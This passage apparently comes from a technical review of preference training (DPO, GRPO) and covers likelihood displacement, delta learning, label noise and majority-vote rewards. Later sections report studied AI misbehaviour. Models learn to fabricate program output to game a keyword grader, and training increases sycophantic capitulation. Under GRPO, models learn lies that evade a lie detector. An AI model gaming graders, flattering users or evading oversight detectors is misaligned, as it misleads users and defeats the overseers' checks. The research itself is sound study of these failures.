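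Razin and colleagues then found the same problem in safety training whose only goal was to teach models to refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two answers to each prompt from the model and preferred refusals to compliant answers. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, and they used a separate reward model to pick the better one. DPO lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

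Razin and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which pairs cause the damage. *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) had attributed it to pairs that differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues grouped pairs from two general preference datasets by edit distance and found that it didn't predict whether the preferred answer became less likely. But the two answers in each pair were mostly written separately, so probably few pairs were as similar as a mistake and its one-word correction.

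A measure based on the model's internal vectors worked much better. Let H be the sum of these vectors over all the positions in an answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

which has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to lose probability. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one. This suggests, though nobody seems to have tested it, that a correction which only deletes a false claim is riskier than one which replaces it with something of similar length.

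Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

### Nearly correct answers in GRPO

GRPO has a similar problem, because a group can contain failures that are almost identical to its successes. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) took questions whose eight rollouts included both right and wrong answers. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update to the same starting model and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed. It barely rose on some questions and fell on others, and they call both cases lazy likelihood displacement.

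On the questions with the smallest gains, the failed answers tended to be nearly correct or to have the right answer in the wrong format. One question was how many odd numbers below 30 are also prime. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 in the last step, giving eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token in that answer, including the correct list. The penalties that most harmed the right answers included those on "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which any good solution would use.

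Their remedy uses the similarity of the model's internal vectors to estimate how much penalising each token in a wrong answer would harm the right answers, and reduces the penalty where the estimated harm is large. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
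| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The gains are consistent but fragile. The 3-billion-parameter model's improvement comes almost entirely from AMC, a small benchmark where it solved five more questions. It did slightly worse on two of the larger benchmarks.

Deng and colleagues also tried removing the penalties. On many questions this raised the probability of the sampled right answers several times as much as GRPO did, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's final accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with GRPO. A smaller rise in that probability is therefore not always a bad sign, since the model may be learning other ways to reach the right answer.

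The effect can make training collapse in agents that use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer, and GRPO penalised that search along with the later mistake. The probability of right answers fell slowly at first, even while rewards were rising, then dropped sharply. All four models they trained with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps.

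Their fix adds a penalty when an action in an answer with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely. The penalty applies only to the tokens that lost probability. Training stayed stable with a penalty weight of 0.2, but a weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% with GRPO alone to 48.0% with the penalty for a 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version. The GRPO figures come from an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse.

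### Edit size, position and anchoring

The meaning of the words an edit changes matters more than their number. Changing "two restaurants" to "three restaurants" replaces one word and fully corrects the answer. Changing "Never" to "No" replaces the entire answer but gives the model almost no information about whether to agree. Pairs in which both answers are refusals have the same weakness. An edit helps when it changes the words that made the answer wrong, and it can misdirect training when both versions are right or wrong in the same way.

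The position of the edit should also matter, though no known experiment has tested this by moving the same edit around. Shared text cancels only up to the first difference, so the update is most focused when the mistake comes late and the overseer copies everything before it exactly. GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the restaurant answer reworded the first sentence, so the corrected number was only one of many things the model trained on. In GRPO, the model writes each answer separately, so correct steps rarely cancel exactly, and GRPO penalizes the ones in the wrong answer.

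Small edits are safer to train on when the loss discourages the preferred answer from becoming less likely. DPO-Positive, the method from *Smaug*, adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model trained with this method, DPO-Positive helps most when the two answers differ by only a few edits. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes DPO's underlying objective to stop the probabilities of both answers from falling towards zero.

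Keeping the preferred answer's probability up helps only if that answer is worth learning and the model can learn it. APO-zero did badly with answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, even though training the model to imitate them helped. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) found that answers GPT-4V had heavily revised hardly gained probability under ordinary DPO. They gained much more when the researchers first trained the model toward them.

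The danger also depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning, and notes that only a few answers to such problems are correct. If a correct proof loses probability, that probability will probably move to a wrong one. The danger is smaller for an email, which has many good versions.

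## Preference pairs in which both answers are weak or equally good

A model trained with DPO can learn from a pair of weak answers as long as the preferred one is better than the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) call this gap in quality the delta in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can learn from the gap even when it already writes better answers than the preferred one.

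### More headings than either answer contains

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer. They trained copies of it on answers with two, three or nine headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on nine headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on three headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on two headings | 2.9 |
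| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

DPO on pairs that preferred an answer with three headings to one with two led the model to turn nearly every word into a heading, even though it already wrote more than three before training. When both answers had three headings, the number hardly changed. SFT on the same three-heading answers reduced the number, probably because it gives the model an example to match, whereas a preference pair only indicates a direction. Even so, SFT on answers with nine headings led the model to write more than nine.

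### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

In the next test, the paired answers differed in overall quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. The 8B model was then trained with DPO to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's, so the training data contained no answer better than it could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the reversed control suggests that it came from the direction of the preference and not from DPO training in general.

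Geng and colleagues then compared their approach with Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for post-training. Tülu 3's preference data came from strong models, and GPT-4o judged the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had one small model write every preferred answer and a smaller one write every rejected answer. No judge compared the answers. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

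| Preference data | Score of the preferred model | Score of the rejected model | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | | 63.0 |

The best of the three cheap datasets matched the original. Its preferred answers came from a model about as good as Tülu overall and much better at maths, so some of the gain may be Tülu catching up with that model. The other two datasets are clearer evidence, because Tülu improved after learning to prefer answers from models that scored lower than it did. When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, its labels matched the model-size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave a similar result (62.9).

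### How good the preferred answer has to be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, to separate the effect of the answers' quality from the effect of the gap between them. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The preferred answers had to come from a model that wasn't much worse than the one being trained, but improving them beyond that added little. With SFT, by contrast, the model improved only when the answers came from a stronger model.

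Training on two datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model, while the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The paired answers were close in quality, all of them were much better than Tülu's own, and both answers in a pair became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was pushing the model away from good behaviour.

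These results seem to conflict with the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. The two views are easier to reconcile with a formula for where DPO would end up if it trained to the optimum. Let C(y) be the probability that the source of the preferred answers writes y, and R(y) the same for the source of the rejected ones. If someone shows us two answers without labels, the odds that y₁ was the preferred one are C(y₁)R(y₂) to C(y₂)R(y₁). DPO's loss is lowest when the model's implicit rewards reproduce these odds, which happens when

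π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · (C(y) / R(y))^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, R cancels π₀ and the model ends up copying C, so the quality of the preferred answers limits the model's quality. But developers often use a β of around 0.1, which makes the exponent about 10 and puts the optimum far beyond C in whatever direction C differs from R. If C and R are the same, the ratio is 1 and the optimum is the reference model. Real training usually stops long before the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

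### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is 1 if x lies on the positive side of an ideal direction θ\*, and 0 otherwise. Each classifier is also defined by a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and θ\*. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° away, while teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° away.

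1. The student trains to prefer the better teacher's label, y⁺, to the worse teacher's, y⁻. One input changes the student by a multiple of (y⁺ − y⁻)x. This is zero when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements.
2. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along v, the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.
3. The part of v that points along θ\* is α⁺ − α⁻, where α is the cosine of each teacher's angle. This is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. Here it is 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279.
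4. The rest of v is error. A small step helps the student if (α⁺ − α⁻)(1 − α₀²) is greater than α₀e, where α₀ is the student's cosine and e measures how closely the error in v lines up with the student's own.
5. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so e is usually close to zero. With these three accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs help.

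The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it can be tiny. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student in this example can reach at most 80.2%. With too much training it falls towards 57%, below both teachers. If both teachers err in the same direction, the student can reach at most about 87%, because shared errors largely cancel in the difference. Models from one family probably share many of their mistakes, which might help explain why pairing them works so well, but the experiments don't test this.

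### Olmo 3's preference data

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI trained with this method. For the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, giving a pool of 200,000 pairs. In a test with a 7B model, further SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The DPO model still scored higher after reinforcement learning, at 74.1 compared with 71.9 for the SFT model.

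The situation in Geng and colleagues' experiments was slightly different, because Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks and was much stronger than the student. The Olmo team thinks imitation failed because the student had already trained on better data.

For the models that answer without long reasoning, the team first tried to update an older pipeline, in which a judge chose between answers from many models. They switched to a better judge and used newer models to write the answers.

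| Preference data for a 7B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| From the older pipeline | 55.5 |
| From the modernised pipeline | 55.4 |
| Modernised, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

Better answers and a better judge gave no improvement. The team thinks this happened because the newer models were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers no longer differed meaningfully. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse added two points.

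### Replications in 2026

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on an 8B reasoning model. Pairs of one answer from a 7B model and one from a 3B model, neither checked for correctness, worked about as well as pairs of right and wrong answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the 7B model's answers made the 8B model worse.

They also built pairs from a single model's answers to 3,500 maths problems, in all four combinations of right and wrong. The student's maths score rose from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0 in every case, even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned mostly from the quality of the reasoning. But reversing a pair's labels reverses DPO's first update, so a difference between right and wrong answers can't easily explain a gain in both directions. Some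 of the gain may come from DPO training in general, or from chance.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, mostly failed to reproduce the benefit. They replaced the answers in a judged preference dataset with pairs from a larger and a smaller model in the same family, keeping the prompts. The original dataset raised a 1B OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.80 points, while the replacements lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on answers from a single pair of Qwen3 models than on the judged data, so the first model's small size can't fully explain the result.

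Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If a feature appears in a share p⁺ of the preferred answers and p⁻ of the rejected ones, that feature alone identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½·|p⁺ − p⁻|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, counting bullet points gives the right label 70% of the time, and collecting more pairs doesn't change this. The longer answer was preferred in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the judged data. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the preferred answers to maths questions from the rejected ones.

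As a partial remedy, Curci and colleagues drew the answers from nine models, still without a judge. This improved on single pairs for three of the four students they tested, though the judged data remained better. They didn't remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the failure is indirect. The Olmo team controlled length more directly by limiting the difference between answers to 100 tokens in its chat data.

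### Differences that nobody meant to teach

Olmo 3's pairs also taught the model to give in to users. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, then objected to their correct answers. The 7B Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training on only the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

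Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained students on 15 pairs of models and found that the log ratio of the two models' rates predicted the student's rate well (R² = 0.76). This fits the formula for DPO's optimum, which depends on the ratio between the two sources. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

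The pairs looked harmless. Only 11 contained a factual correction from the user, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. A judge found that the rejected answers agreed with the user's views slightly more often than the preferred ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs had little effect, but about 200,000 remained, and in another test, 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full increase. An overseer who checked each pair would have found nothing to correct, but would have found the problem by comparing the two models that wrote the pairs.

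### When both answers improve together

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO to prefer the best to the worst. The improved model then does the same with new prompts. Both answers in each pair come from the current model, so the rejected answers improve along with the preferred ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini score both answers over four rounds of this training. The gap between them shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more alike. Part of the shrinkage may come from the scale, which stops at five points. They also proved that

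‖s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)‖ ≤ K·‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, h is the internal representation of the answer, and K depends on the pair. If the two representations become identical, DPO's update is zero.

Two equally good answers with different wording can still produce a large update, but its direction has little to do with quality. Over many pairs, the effects of random wording differences tend to cancel out, while those of a consistent difference add up, as when a judge favors longer answers.

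Wang and colleagues kept the score gap between chosen and rejected answers large by also sampling from the initial model and using the worst answer from either model as the rejected one. Suppose the initial model's scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and training raises the average to 4 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.3. The expected gap between the best and worst of seven answers is about 2.7 standard deviations, so it falls from 2.7 points to 0.8. The expected gap between the new model's best answer and the initial model's worst is 3.8 points.

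The full method also improves the preferred answers. It trains a temporary model on these pairs, replaces the preferred answers with that model's answers where those score higher, and then trains the current model on the improved pairs. This doubles the training in each round, so the researchers compared two rounds of the full method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table shows how often a judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions.

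| Training | Rounds | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 5.96 | 8.73 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69 | 19.92 |
| With older rejected answers | 4 | 29.06 | 25.73 |
| With older rejected and newer preferred answers | 2 | 29.44 | 27.94 |

Most of the improvement came from older rejected answers. The benefit was much smaller for a 70B model, whose win rate rose from 32.91 to 33.66.

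This fix could also amplify unwanted changes, because a newer model differs from the initial one in more than quality. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this with personality traits, using the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected. The traits did not grow stronger when each round restarted training from the initial model. The formula predicts amplification here for any β below 1, so in this case it overstates DPO's effect.

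*TPMM-DPO* (2026) improved repeated DPO by using a weighted blend of earlier models as the reference model. The win rate reached 38.8, whereas under ordinary repeated DPO it peaked at 28.7 in the second round and fell to 23.4 in the third. Because this method changes the reference model and not the pairs, the result doesn't show that a shrinking gap between the paired answers caused the decline.

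*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) paired right answers with wrong ones on school maths problems and added an SFT term to DPO's loss. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, 78.0% after two, and eventually 81.6%. Checking answers against a key ensures that the two answers in every pair differ in correctness as long as the model makes mistakes, although fewer problems supply such pairs as it improves.

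### Cleaning one side of a dataset or both

Suppose the preferred and rejected answers differ only in how often they contain some flaw. The formula for DPO's optimum then becomes

final odds of the flaw = starting odds × (odds in preferred answers / odds in rejected answers)^(1/β)

The table applies this to a model that starts with the flaw in 30% of its answers.

| What the overseer cleans | Flaw in preferred answers | Flaw in rejected answers | Final rate, β = 1 | Final rate, β = 0.5 |
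|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Preferred answers | 1% | 30% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Rejected answers | 10% | 1% | 82% | 98% |

Removing a flaw from both the preferred and rejected answers gives the best-looking dataset, but DPO then leaves the flaw as common as it was before training. SFT on the clean answers can still reduce the flaw, because it trains the model to imitate them. Cleaning only the rejected answers is worse than doing nothing, because the flaw then appears only in the preferred answers and DPO teaches the model to produce it. An overseer could do this by accident, for instance by switching to a more careful model for the rejected answers alone.

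The Olmo team filtered the preferred answers in its reasoning data but left the rejected ones unfiltered because their errors might provide useful contrast. Some content, such as passwords, is too dangerous to keep even in rejected answers.

If neither answer in a pair has the flaw, an overseer can restore the contrast by adding the flaw to a copy of a good answer and using that copy as the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suggest corrupting existing data this way but didn't test it. The two answers would be nearly identical, so the overseer would need to check that training doesn't make the model less likely to produce the good one.

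## Failures that are given a different label

Relabelling every failure in a group as a pass leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. More often, only some labels are wrong, for instance because a checker rejects a correct answer in an unusual format or a judge model accepts a wrong answer.

### How wrong labels shrink the contrast

Suppose a grader marks a fraction a of failures as passes and a fraction b of passes as failures, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the expected gap between them is

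(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With perfect labels, the gap is 1. When the two error rates add up to 1, a wrong answer is as likely as a right one to be marked as a pass, so the gap is zero. If they add up to more than 1, wrong answers are rewarded more on average than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

As before, let p be the model's success rate and D the average score (the gradient of the log-probability) of its successes minus that of its failures. The share of answers with a pass mark is q = a + (1 − a − b)p. In a large group, the expected updates are

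Dr. GRPO: (1 − a − b)·p(1−p)·D

GRPO: (1 − a − b)·p(1−p)·D / √(q(1−q))

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor for both methods. The square root is the standard deviation of the labels. It is never negative, so dividing by it changes the size of the update but not its direction. In a small group, the standard deviation varies from sample to sample. The average direction still stays the same as long as the errors are independent, because an answer marked as a pass never gets a negative advantage and one marked as a failure never gets a positive one.

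The table gives the size of GRPO's expected update in a large group, relative to its size with perfect labels.

| Failures marked as passes | Passes marked as failures | 1 − a − b | Model solves 10% | Model solves 50% | Model solves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
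| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

A lenient grader does more damage on hard problems, where false passes far outnumber the few real ones, while a strict grader does more damage on easy problems.

For the same reason, Wong and colleagues' simulated monitor would give no protection if it were wrong half the time. In DPO, swapping a pair's labels reverses its first update, so swapping a fraction f of the pairs multiplies the average first update by 1 − 2f, which is zero when f is one half.

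### Training with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues tested the formula on about 10,000 Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO in groups of eight, without a KL penalty, and flipped the true labels at random. The last column gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first try, averaged over five runs.

| Failures marked as passes | Passes marked as failures | 1 − a − b | Solved |
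|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when the factor was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The two rows with a factor of 0.3 also differ in the expected direction. For a problem the model solves 13% of the time, the expected update in a group of eight is about 33% of its normal size when only passes have wrong labels and 27% when only failures do. The collapse in the last row is larger than expected for a factor of −0.1. Answers that ran past the length limit also received no reward, which may have pushed the true factor lower.

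Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided the factor is positive. They trained for only two passes over the data, so they didn't test whether the models with noisy labels would catch up. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, noisy labels make the final success rate strictly lower, because they weaken the reward but not the pull towards the reference policy.

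Models also differ in ways the formula leaves out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed all the rewards on some questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the factor was still 0.4.

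A trainer who knows the error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

which has the right average for both passes and failures. But this only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes, so El Mansouri and colleagues apply their correction after normalising. It raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on code when the rewards came from imperfect reward models. The correction assumes that the errors are random. According to Gupta and Joshi, a similar method failed on wrong labels copied from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

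### Errors that follow a pattern

A grader's error rate depends on which answers the model writes, and training changes those answers. Suppose a grader initially accepts 10% of a model's failures, so a is 0.1 and the factor 1 − a is 0.9. If it accepts failures at random, the factor stays at 0.9. If it accepts exactly those failures that contain a certain word, training makes the word more common. As more failures contain it, a rises towards 1 and the factor falls towards zero.

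Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always compute the true answer. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A grader that rejected right answers in one common format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format and then received correct labels.

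Systematic false passes did more damage. One grader accepted wrong sums that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so almost every answer earned the same reward, whether it was correct or only close, and learning stalled.

Other graders accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with correct labels, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can write "Certainly" and then solve the problem as usual. But to use the word "python", the models learned to write a program and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The false-pass rate at the start of training didn't predict which graders would cause a collapse.

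A systematic grading error does less harm if the model can't learn to trigger it or gets too little reward for doing so. A word that earned a false pass only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. They conclude that the pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their number.

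### Majority votes that reward a shared mistake

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on problems without an answer key. It answers each problem many times, and the most common answer serves as the label. This method marks a wrong answer as correct exactly when it is the model's most common answer, so the grading errors are systematic.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 answers to one problem. Eighteen share one wrong result, ten are right, and four have other wrong results. Majority voting marks 18 of the 22 failures as passes and all ten right answers as failures, so the factor is 1 − 18/22 − 1, or −0.82. The table shows the advantages under several treatments.

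| Treatment | 18 shared wrong answers | 10 right answers | 4 other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the majority | +0.882 | −1.134 | −1.134 |
| Reject the majority, reward nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject the majority, reward the runner-up | −0.674 | +1.483 | −0.674 |
| Reject the majority, reward everything else | −0.882 | +1.134 | +1.134 |

Rejecting the majority answer stops training from reinforcing it. But if no other answer gets a reward, all 32 rewards are zero, and without any contrast between them GRPO can't favor the ten right answers. The option in the last row would restore contrast without anyone having to find the right answer, although it would also reward the four other wrong answers. TRUER doesn't use this option.

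Most rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose only two of 32 answers are right, and the most common wrong answer appears five times. Majority voting then rewards those five answers and neither of the right ones. The other 25 answers, or 78%, get the correct reward, but the factor is 1 − 5/30 − 1, or −0.17. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

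TRUER adds a corrector, a second language model trained on a separate set of problems with known answers. Its training gives extra weight to majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are right. During the main training, the corrector checks one solution with the most common answer, scores it from 0 to 9, and accepts the answer if the score is 5 or more. Otherwise, it checks the second most common answer. If it rejects that one too, no answer gets a reward.

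Shen and colleagues applied majority voting and the corrector to the same 92,160 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model.

| | Majority vote | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rewarded | 4,012 | 1,081 |
| Right answers not rewarded | 1,088 | 2,284 |
| Groups with contrast, out of 2,880 | 2,557 | 2,105 |

The corrector mostly removed wrong labels without replacing them. It corrected 48 wrong labels and withdrew another 357, along with 99 correct ones. The second check also accepted 25 wrong alternatives.

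After training, this model answered 70.5% of its training problems correctly, compared with 69.6% under majority voting and 70.9% with true labels. A version that rejected majorities without checking the runner-up scored 70.0%. So rejection and recovery each added about 0.4 points, and neither gain was clearly larger than sampling error. The full method helped more where majority voting worked badly. On a set of 40 competition problems, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.5% to 60.2%, though true labels gave 88.2%.

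Rejection was enough on one problem, where the corrector rejected a common wrong answer three times and rewarded the right minority answer instead. The model then gave the right answer in 24 of 32 final samples, while the model trained on majority votes never did. On another problem, the corrector kept the wrong majority answer from earning a reward on all eight visits but never accepted a replacement, and neither model answered correctly at the end.

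### Failures that score better than worse failures

GRPO can reinforce a failure even when every label is correct. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was correct. A correct judgement earned a reward of 1 or 0.5, depending on how clearly the model preferred the correct solution, and a wrong one earned −1 or −2.

In one of the paper's examples, a wrong judgement earned −1 in a group with a mean reward of −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125 before normalisation. A group of eight wrong judgements has this mean if seven earn −1 and one earns −2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of that group, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.378 and the worst one gets −2.646. In an early training batch, 18% of answers were failures with positive advantages.

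CoRPO sets the baseline to zero whenever the group's mean is negative, so that no failure can get a positive advantage. This should matter less than the change of sign suggests, because changing a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update. On a problem that the model almost always gets wrong, training with either baseline still moves it from judgements that earn −2 towards those that earn −1. Rating both solutions the same earns −1, so the model can learn to hedge with either baseline. Garg and colleagues' change mainly affects individual updates, by weakening the positive ones early in training.

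The results were mixed. After training on code, CoRPO averaged 61.7% on maths, compared with 60.2% for GRPO, but 65.5% on code, compared with 67.1% for GRPO. After training on maths, the two scored nearly the same on code (47.2% and 47.0%), and GRPO scored 1.5 points higher on maths.

Reinforcing the better failure is useful if a higher score means the answer is closer to being right, but harmful if the score rewards something else, such as sounding less certain.

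### Labels from a lie detector

A detector can also determine which failures keep a bad label. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a cheap labeller who prefers a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth unless a detector flags the lie. They built about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. A reply counted as deceptive if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation.

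They trained the detector on 5% of the conversations, using the true labels and the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detector then helped label the rest. As in the recontextualization experiments, a truthful reply was worth 1, a lie the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie it missed was worth 2. These values determined how often the simulated labeller preferred each reply, so it preferred a missed lie to a truthful reply about 73% of the time.

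DPO trained the model directly on the resulting pairs. GRPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs to grade the model's own answers. Both methods started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred replies.

With GRPO, the rate of deception changed sharply with the detector's accuracy. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, the trained models deceived users in more than 85% of answers. In one run with a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of answers were deceptive. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

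With these values, lying would earn no more reward on average than honesty if the detector caught 70% of lies and missed the rest at random, so the GRPO models must have learned to tell the kinds of lies it misses. GRPO samples several answers to each question, so it can make the lies that earn a high reward more common. DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per question, written by other models. The DPO models learned roughly how often the labels favoured lying, but apparently not which lies the detector would miss.

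A strong KL penalty also kept models trained with GRPO honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, weak penalties led to about 90% undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which here was already mostly honest, so it wouldn't have the same effect on a model that already lied.

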